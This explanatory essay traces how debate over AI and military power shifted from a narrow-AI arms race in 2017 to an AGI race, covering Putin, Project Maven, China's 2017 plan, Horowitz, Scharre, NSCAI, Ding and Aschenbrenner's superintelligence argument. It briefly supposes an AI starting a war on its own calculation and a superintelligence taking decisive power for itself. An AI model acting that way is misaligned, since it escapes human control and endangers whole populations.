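# How the debate over AI and military power shifted from an arms race to an AGI race

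## What did people mean by an "AI arms race" in 2017?

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and military power is about whether power goes to the country that first builds the most capable AI or to the one that uses AI most widely and skilfully, whoever invented it. The question reached a wide public in 2017, when political leaders and technology executives began to describe AI as a contest between states and journalists called that contest an arms race. Security scholars reserve the phrase for abnormally fast military build-ups by rivals who are responding to each other. In the press it could mean almost any competition in technology, and people applied it to killer robots, Chinese industrial policy and the spending of American internet companies.

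People used the term "AI" just as loosely. Narrow AI handles a limited task, such as recognising objects in drone video, and was the only kind that armed forces had in 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across the whole economy and that is not itself a weapon. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the combustion engine, and contrasts it with the battleships and nuclear weapons of earlier arms races. If that is right, many countries will compete at once, and civilian work will be hard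 to separate from military work.

### Killer robots and drone video

Two years earlier, the phrase had a fairly exact meaning. On 28 July 2015, at an international AI conference, researchers issued an open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition included armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. In the text republished by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015), the signatories wrote that such weapons would be feasible within years and that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 20,000 people signed, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was among the researchers, and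 endorsers from outside the field included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

The signatories feared that autonomous weapons would spread easily and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would buy them on the black market. A country that starts such an arms race gains no lasting advantage, because everyone else soon has the same weapons. Vladimir Putin would suggest nearly the opposite in 2017.

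The Pentagon's best-known AI project of the time was more modest. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that founded it, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Work told the new team to supply software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert the analysts, and to build it into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. He said the project was needed to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but its first use was to be against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team began with six members and that the military had already used the team's software successfully against ISIS.

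"We are in an AI arms race," Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marines, the team's chief, told a technology conference, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He said the race was happening in industry, among the five big internet companies, and put commercial investment in the previous year at $36 billion. So the competitors in Cukor's race were firms, and the Pentagon was a customer that still had to learn how to buy their products. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," he said. His team was labelling data, buying graphics processors and working on 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and he did not expect AI to select targets "any time soon".

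### China's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English translation, *Full Translation*, within weeks. In the plan's first paragraph, the State Council states its aim of building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI, and a few lines later it describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". The plan's targets are not about military rivalry, though this language might suggest otherwise.

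| By | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

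A trillion RMB was then worth about $150 billion. Every figure in the targets measures the size of an industry. The goals for 2025 and 2030 do list defence as a field of application, alongside others such as manufacturing, medicine and cities.

Most of the plan concerns the economy and public services. The State Council wanted AI in factories, farms, warehouses and banks, as well as in schools, hospitals, courts, traffic control and care for the elderly. It also wanted AI for policing and for early warning of threats to social stability. It cited an ageing population, a strained environment and the economy's need for a new source of growth. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips and had far too few leading researchers.

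One of the plan's six "focus tasks" covers the armed forces, and it runs to ten sentences in translation. AI is to support command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction", a term that covers planning, war-gaming and simulation. The rest is about sharing between civilians and soldiers, which Chinese officials call military-civil fusion. Universities, companies and the arms industry are to set up regular channels of communication, civilian researchers are to join defence projects, and both sides are to share standards and research platforms. HDIAC's *The Future of Destruction*, an article from an American defence information centre, cites the plan's sentence about AI becoming "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation" and identifies the hallmarks of a new arms race. Two sentences earlier, the State Council also asked for defence AI to move into civilian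 use.

The State Council's targets do not include AGI. The closest it came was in a long list of research topics, which includes "brain-inspired" computing and combined human-machine systems whose learning might "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". In December, the industry ministry followed up with a three-year action plan for developing the AI industry. Triolo and Kania translated this plan into English in *Translation*.

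### Putin's lesson and Musk's reply

Putin made his remark at a careers event for schoolchildren, an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. The organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are about choosing a profession and Russia's need to do better than countries with larger populations and more advanced technology. He called those countries competitors rather than enemies, and did not mention AI in these remarks.

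Putin told pupils that AI was the future "not only for Russia but for all humankind", and said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), a university blog post, reproduces the opening of a WIRED report whose headline referred to a "new global arms race" among superpowers.

Putin also said it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the Associated Press's translation. If Russia came to lead, he said, it would share its technology with the world as it already shared its nuclear technology. The offer promised less than it seems to, since Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its warheads. The Moscow Times also reported his forecast that drones would fight the wars of the near future, and that a side whose drones had lost would have no choice but to surrender. He concluded that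 Russia should start work at once so as not to end up at the back of the line. Levine (2017), in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, wrote that the more reassuring remarks "were lost in the din". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, similarly complained that "more excitable outlets" had portrayed Putin as announcing a Russian plan to take over the world.

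Musk answered on Twitter three days later: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Fortune, 2017). He named China and Russia and expected every country with strong computer science to follow. In a second post, he added that an AI might start the war if it calculated that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely path to victory. Someone objected that only a corporation could build such a powerful system, since governments were incapable of such innovation. Musk replied that governments could obtain companies' AI at gunpoint if they needed to (The Express Tribune, *AI can trigger World War III*).

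Those posts contain two fears. One is that rival states will stumble into war, which could happen without any great advance in the technology. The other is that a machine will make strategy for itself, which would require far more capable AI than software that finds trucks in drone footage. Meyer connected Putin's worry about monopoly with the second fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, like Musk, thought AI might advance to superintelligence so quickly that the leading system would leave competing research efforts far behind, giving enormous power to its owner or to the system itself. Theorists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, because its holder could impose its will on all rivals. People were therefore already discussing a race to superintelligence in September 2017, as a danger to avoid. But Putin had said nothing to show that he had superintelligence in mind, and his only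 military example was drones.

Defence specialists mostly focused on current AI rather than AGI. Elsa Kania, a researcher at CNAS who works from Chinese military sources, wrote that month that AGI or superintelligence merited discussion but was "a relatively distant possibility". In *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, Kania (2017) wrote that recent progress had been in machine learning, especially computer vision, pattern recognition and language processing.

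### How Chinese officers saw AI

In *Battlefield Singularity*, published in November, Kania (2017) studied what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected from AI. She drew on official plans, military journals, press reports and patents, and stated in a footnote that by "AI" she meant narrow AI. The officers she read believed that war was moving from an "informatized" stage, built on networks and information technology, to an "intelligentized" one in which AI would be central to military power. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" and predicted a profound military revolution.

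In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and the PLA held high-level seminars on the result. Some strategists took the win as proof that a machine could do the kind of reasoning a commander does. This is a large inference, since Go players, unlike commanders, see the whole board and cannot change the rules. Chinese researchers acknowledged some of the difficulties, writing that data for training such systems were scarce, and data about an opponent's forces scarcer still. Even so, Kania found the PLA unusually interested in AI that would advise commanders, while the American military was concentrating on more immediate, tactical uses such as Maven.

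The "singularity" in her title is the term some PLA writers used for a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Commanders would then supervise the machines ("on the loop") without approving each action ("in the loop"). Elsewhere the word often refers to machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence, but narrow AI would be enough for the change these writers described, and some air and missile defences were already highly automated.

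Kania was cautious about how much to conclude from these writings. The PLA had no formal AI strategy that she could find, officers probably disagreed with one another, and some of the enthusiasm was "perhaps irrational". The institutions for military-civil fusion were more firmly established. Early in 2017 the Communist Party had set up a commission under Xi Jinping to move technology between the civilian and military sectors. Its office was among the agencies responsible for carrying out the July plan, which suggests that the plan's ten sentences on defence understate the effort. The voice-recognition company iFlytek had held a licence to do business with the PLA since 2014. The rivals were also reacting to each other. PLA researchers followed the Pentagon's programmes closely and feared a "generational gap" between the two forces, while Kania urged the United States to prepare for a future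 without technological predominance. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, told a CNAS conference that the American lead would last about five years, the NZ Herald reported.

### What the 2017 statements left open

Schmidt did not explain what China would be able to do militarily once it had caught up, and most of the year's pronouncements had the same gap. Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world, but did not specify which kind of AI he meant. It was also unclear who could be the "leader". AIwire's *Putin* (2017) took the word to cover a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. The difference matters because a company that leads in AI has no army. Putin's only account of how a lead would bring victory was a battle between drones, and he did not explain why a state with nuclear weapons would surrender after losing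 it.

It was just as unclear how long a lead would last. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) sets out two possibilities. If private companies drive the technology, military uses may spread quickly and the first country to develop them will gain little. If commercial AI proves hard to adapt for war, existing powers such as the United States and China could keep a first-mover advantage, and a country that failed to adapt would fall further behind.

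Kania drew on history and came closest to describing how technology becomes power. In the last military revolution, which produced precision weapons and stealth, the United States had the better technology, but Soviet theorists were the first to grasp how it would change warfare. They developed the idea of joining sensors and long-range weapons into a single "reconnaissance-strike complex". From such cases, Kania concluded that success would depend heavily on how well a military organisation adapted, including in its doctrine, training and recruitment. She thought that the PLA might be the first to develop new ways of fighting, but that its commanders' habit of micromanaging their subordinates might undermine the result.

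## Why did defence analysts of 2018–2021 say that adoption would decide?

A long line of scholarship supported Kania's point about organisation. Political scientists who study military innovation had found that inventing a technology rarely shifts the balance of power by itself, and that the gains go to whichever armed force reorganises to use it. Between 2018 and 2021, several American defence analysts applied this finding to AI. They stressed adoption, meaning the money, training, doctrine and procurement needed to put a technology to use.

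### Horowitz and the aircraft carrier

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the case most fully in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He began by describing AI as an "enabler" that, unlike a single-purpose missile, can steer a vehicle, interpret images or help to coordinate a battle. Much the same software can tag holiday photographs and drone video. Analysts therefore can't tell much about a country's military strength just from knowing that it has good AI.

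Horowitz used his "adoption capacity theory", developed for earlier innovations, to work out how AI would affect military power. In this theory, an innovation's financial and organisational requirements govern how fast it spreads and who gains from it. The financial requirements depend on the cost of each unit of hardware and whether the technology has a commercial market or only a military one. The organisational requirements depend on how far the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or threatens its highest-status members, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. High costs keep poor states from adopting an innovation, but organisational upheaval can stop rich states too, and the balance of power is most likely to change when it does.

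His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain had the best battleship fleet in the world and at first used carriers to launch spotter planes for it. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking force, and this changed naval war. Carriers were hard to copy even after everyone had seen them work. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and the Chinese navy, after two decades of effort, was only starting to become competent when Horowitz wrote.

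Horowitz saw the same pattern in the Pentagon. Project Maven was easy to adopt because software that sorts drone video threatens nobody's career. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it without a pilot, was harder to adopt. A stealthy armed successor might have done some of the work of crewed aircraft. The Navy instead spent its money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters. If the United States one day falls behind, Horowitz wrote, people may look back on that choice as "the canary in the coal mine".

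Horowitz admitted two of the theory's weak points. Arguments based on a military's openness to change may be circular, because it is hard to measure whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. He also allowed, in a footnote, that nuclear weapons are arguably an exception to the whole pattern, given their unique destructive power. Anyone who thinks AGI would resemble nuclear weapons more than aircraft carriers can therefore accept everything Horowitz wrote about carriers and still conclude that the inventor wins.

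### Would military AI spread?

Horowitz thought commercial AI would spread fast because companies copy one another for profit and many publish their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Running a trained algorithm also takes far less computing power than creating it. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could then be leaders or close followers, and rival militaries would end up with systems of similar quality. They would compete on how many systems they had and how they planned to use them. In the Battle of France in 1940, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won because it combined them better. Horowitz thought this kind of competition would resemble the late nineteenth-century contest among half a dozen countries over steel, chemicals and electricity more than the space race.

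Military-only AI would spread more slowly. Software that manages a battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart, and any fielded system needs protection against hacking, deception and electronic attack. Rivals would have to steal such systems or develop their own, so the first country to field them would keep its advantage for longer. Only powers such as the United States, China and Russia would compete. The leader could still lose its advantage. For example, a Chinese force more willing than the American one to trust battle-management software might gain an advantage in the Pacific.

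Horowitz expected that if training advanced algorithms cost more than companies in most countries could afford, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. AI would then be a commercial technology that only a handful of firms could afford to develop, which fits neither scenario neatly. He left open how likely this outcome was.

He confined all of this to narrow AI because narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, and because experts disagreed about whether AGI that outpaces humans was near or hundreds of years away. He cited a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. He reported that half of the researchers believed an AI system would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049, and that about 75 percent thought it could take until 2090. (The survey asked for probabilities, so these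 are strictly the dates by which the pooled forecast reached 50 and 75 percent.) He concluded from the four-decade gap on this one task that nobody knew when AGI would arrive.

Near the end he briefly discussed AGI, and conceded that the idea of a two-country race fits it better than it fits narrow AI. Being first would matter if the winner could lock in its economic or military leadership, so that others could not adopt the technology or adopted it too late to matter. In a single sentence, without giving an argument, he said he thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive as a discrete event or that one country's lead would be large enough to lock in its leadership.

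### Scharre's test for an arms race

Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, argued against the phrase "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used a definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which roughly comparable rivals sharply increase their military spending at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

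The United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry, but Scharre based his case on spending. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a defence budget of just over $700 billion.

That figure is a share of one year's budget, while Wallace's thresholds are rates of growth, so the two can't be compared directly. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in a single year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. AI spending would have had to rise by $70 billion, to fifteen times its level, to increase the budget by 10 percent on its own. No such rise was happening in 2020. The test is also limited, because two countries could compete fiercely over cheap software for years without reaching Wallace's thresholds. Scharre acknowledged that AI systems are harder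 to count than ships or missiles, and that private companies did most of the investing.

### The test in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. That was 42 percent more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), and far above Wallace's threshold at any plausible rate of inflation. The request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had absorbed an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, by 24,070 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

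Much of that jump comes from a change in what the Pentagon counts. An official told the news site Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure is the first to combine all unmanned efforts, including procurement, operations, training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) makes a fairer comparison with the $13.4 billion that officials had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier.

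| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $5 billion, estimated | AI research and development |
| 2026 | $225.9 million, received | The DAWG alone |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion, requested | Autonomous systems |
| 2027 | $53.6 billion, requested | Autonomy, drones and supply under attack, including purchase, operation and training |

On that basis the request roughly quadrupled, though the categories still do not match exactly. No figure after 2020 measures AI alone. The total includes drones that pilots fly by remote control, and it may leave out software that helps intelligence analysts. The extra $40 billion or so is also only about a tenth of the increase the Pentagon wanted. Its other priorities included missile defence and munitions, so even a budget that grew at arms-race speed would not have been evidence of an AI arms race.

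Congress has not agreed to it. All but $1 billion of the DAWG's money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) that on 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence budget, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and the total would probably end up closer to $1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion. Bloomberg Government's percentage implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion, so the committee's figure would mean almost no growth, although the two totals cover slightly different accounts and the 2026 budget included one-off money. The committee lists drones among the areas that deserve more funding, and its summary, *Defense,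 2027*, says it moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular budget.

Wallace's definition also requires a second country. China announced defence budget increases of 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his arms-race range. China does not publish a figure for military AI. By Wallace's test, Scharre's verdict still holds at the end of 2026, though by a smaller margin than in 2021. It would be in doubt if Congress approved a budget like the one the Pentagon requested in April and China responded in kind.

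### The security dilemma

Scharre saw dangers in the competition, which he preferred to call a security dilemma. In international relations, this means a situation in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this is not obviously bad, since making a potential aggressor less secure may deter it. The harm comes when the other state responds and both end up worse off. The idea suits AI better than Wallace's definition does because this can happen without heavy spending.

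Speed is one way everyone could lose. In 2016, the year before he founded Project Maven, Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster than humans, "even if they're bad". Each side would automate more to keep up, until it reached the point that some Chinese writers called a battlefield singularity. Leaders might then be unable to stop a war that moved faster than they could decide. Scharre compared this with stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator has that power over states at war.

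The other danger is that armed forces will field systems before they have tested them properly. Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Hurrying to meet a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. No foreign competitor was involved. The case is good evidence that armed forces skip tests, and it is reasonable to infer that rivalry would make them skip more, which Scharre presented as a risk.

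He advised states to spend more on testing and to let rivals see that they were. He also wanted officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because a commander who believes in one has a reason to cut corners.

### A commission that wanted to win

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 technologists, executives and security specialists with a mandate from Congress, published its *Final Report* in March 2021. The report is full of competitive language, such as a "race for AI supremacy" and the need for America to "win the AI era". In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work described China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

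The commissioners' recommendations to the Pentagon, however, closely matched Horowitz's views. NSCAI's *Chapter 3*, on warfare, states that war with AI "will not hinge on a single new weapon, technology, or operational concept" and will depend on integrating AI into every part of fighting. The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with troops who had basic digital skills and the software and networks to use AI in training and operations. By the end of 2021, they wanted the Pentagon to set measurable goals and define a network that all the services could share. They also wanted it to buy software faster and retire weapons ill-suited to this kind of war. They named a shortage of skilled people, rather than a missing breakthrough, as the greatest obstacle.

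The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon's spending on AI research to grow from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, Marine Corps Times (2021) reported. The starting figure is less than a third of the one Scharre used for almost the same date, a sign of how uncertain these counts are. Even $8 billion would have been little more than 1 percent of the defence budget at the time. The commissioners wanted $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026.

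NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) disagreed with Horowitz and Scharre about the nature of the technology, stating that AI was "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". Two months earlier, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) had called it "a very different kind of general purpose technology". The draft's introduction also ends by claiming that whoever first turns AI developments into applications will have the advantage. A nearly identical passage in the final executive summary instead claims that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". The predicted advantage thus shifted from the best user of AI to the leading developer.

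This is in tension with Schmidt and Work's remark that AI was "diffusing rapidly", because by Horowitz's reasoning, rapid spread destroys a first-mover advantage. Part of the answer is in Schmidt and Work's letter, which says that ordinary tools would spread but that only a few large companies and powerful states might have the computing power and data for the biggest breakthroughs. The commissioners therefore wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. This goal assumes that a country can keep a lead in the inputs to AI even as the products spread.

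AGI hardly figured in any of this. The January draft, which came out 22 months before ChatGPT, gives it a single paragraph. The commissioners judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but thought the United States should work towards more general systems as a long-term goal. They cited no forecast for that timescale, and two pages earlier they had observed that few people five years before would have predicted machines able to write almost human prose.

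### Ding's longer history

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, later gave the adoption argument broader historical support. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that a country gains most from an industrial revolution by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy, a process that takes decades. The usual view had been that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton or electronics. Scharre had touched on this history earlier when he noted that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by 7 percent.

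Japan is his strongest example. In the 1980s Japanese firms took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers by American businesses of all kinds. He traced such differences to what he called skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, universities and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers. His argument implies that counting top researchers or leading models is a poor way to predict which country will gain power from AI, because a few brilliant laboratories cannot substitute for this infrastructure. Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They used the military history of electricity to predict that the effects of AI would be broad and slow and would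 favour countries with a strong civilian industrial base.

The strongest objection is that people caused most of the delay in Ding's cases. Engineers had to learn the new technology, and managers had to redesign factories around it. About forty years passed between the first public power stations and the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s. An AI capable of most cognitive work could itself do much of that engineering and redesign. A country that owned one could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and might not need to wait a generation for its universities to train enough people. The history of steam, electricity and computers can't rule this out, because none of those technologies could help with its own adoption.

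The objection weakens the theory only to the extent that a shortage of skill causes the delay. In Horowitz's military examples, much of the delay had other causes. The Royal Navy had capable engineers but still treated its carriers as scouts for battleships, and the US Navy decided against an armed successor to the X-47B even though the prototype had landed on a ship.

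## How is AGI supposed to give one country a decisive military advantage, and does the argument hold?

Horowitz and the NSCAI commissioners set AGI aside because they thought it remote or unpredictable. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had already examined how it might change the balance of power. The leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains, would be economic as well as military (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). Bostrom thought the outcome depended largely on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before a second got started. If it took decades, several projects would advance together and perhaps none would ever dominate.

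The idea behind the faster scenario goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

### ChatGPT and the forecasts

Müller and Bostrom polled experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050. They noted that some people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. Later surveys of machine-learning researchers put the date further off. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey Horowitz had cited, the pooled forecast of 352 researchers was a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. A late 2019 survey, described in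 *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and another survey in 2022 both put the date at 2060.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. One program could now draft an essay, answer questions about law and write working code, which blurred the line between narrow and general AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. That does not prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but the date had hardly moved in the previous six years. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the same researchers gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

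*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that by October 2026 many people expected AGI within a decade, and a few thought it had already arrived. That is at least eleven years sooner than the 2023 figure, though it describes a trend in opinion rather than a comparable survey result.

Defence specialists took up the subject in 2025. Schmidt co-wrote a strategy for superintelligence in March, and in September Horowitz helped to edit a volume on AGI for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Its contributors disagreed about timing. Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Rendall and colleagues found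 that most international-relations scholars who wrote about AI were still writing about narrow AI.

### Aschenbrenner's chain

The best-known case that AGI would decide the balance of power is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the military argument, which builds on an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, about what happens when AI takes over AI research.

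AI researchers do their work on computers, so AGI could replace them without any advance in robotics. Aschenbrenner thought this could easily happen by the end of 2027, and he estimated that the chips of that time could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. People had been making AI algorithms roughly three times more efficient each year. He supposed that the automated researchers would fit a decade of such progress, a 100,000-fold gain, into one year. He estimated that a gain of about that size separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He thought another such gain on top of AGI would produce superintelligence.

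Aschenbrenner estimated only a tenfold speed-up from an enormous increase in labour because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than people do. He also found a friend's objection compelling. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but add little to progress at the leading laboratories, so extra researchers may matter less than he assumed. And he allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate and take a couple more years. By 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of the feedback loop were arguably visible, since AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering.

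Aschenbrenner imagined that superintelligence would then be used to develop weapons, with billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar figure for technology in general. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, once AI had solved robotics, robot-run factories would produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He admitted that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow progress, but expected older armed forces to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

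Finally, he argues that the leading country could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones would slip across borders and sabotage warheads, and interceptors would outnumber incoming missiles by thousands to one. A lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and after a rapid intelligence explosion "mere months could be decisive".

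### The Gulf War and the arithmetic of a lead

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

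As a purely illustrative example, if the follower's military technology advances by one year every year and the leader's by ten, the gap grows by nine years each year. The leader would then need about 2.2 years to get 20 years ahead. To do it in six months, the leader would have to advance 41 times as fast as the follower.

| Leader's pace compared with the follower's | Time to open a 20-year gap | Time to open a 30-year gap |
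|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 41 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |

A century of progress in just under a decade is slightly more than ten times the normal pace. If the follower gets the same AI three years after the leader and then matches its pace, the gap stops growing at about 27 years of normal progress, which is in the Gulf War range. A one-year delay leaves a gap of about nine years, and a six-month delay about four and a half. Aschenbrenner's pace therefore supports the upper end of his "year or two or three", but not a lead of months. For a lead of months to be decisive, he needs either a much faster explosion or weapons that work without a generation's lead. He suggested some such weapons: superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and engineered diseases.

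The table also covers only designs, whereas in 1991 the coalition had already built its guided bombs and trained with them. If a new weapon takes five years to get from design to service, and the leader has superintelligence two years before the follower, the leader's first new weapons reach its troops three years after the follower gets its own superintelligence. The leader is still ahead, because the follower's factories are slow too, but the follower has had time to steal the designs, prepare countermeasures or attack.

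In the RAND volume, Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, adds that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would have to be manufactured, and would require thousands of small decisions on which people and departments disagree. Aschenbrenner could answer that robots would build and run the new factories. That might shorten the delay a great deal, but ordinary factories would have to build the first robots. Cyberweapons can be copied without a production line, so if a lead of a few months ever decides a war, it will most likely do so through computer networks.

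### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, December 2024) sets out two conditions for the first superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. First, the leap in capability has to be very fast or discontinuous. If it were gradual, rivals would keep up with their own projects, or see where it was heading and interfere. Second, the new capability has to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state's security depends on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a first attack, and a country that still fears losing its cities cannot act freely. The argument covers only superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman thought a country might gain more from AGI by spreading it through its economy than by building it first.

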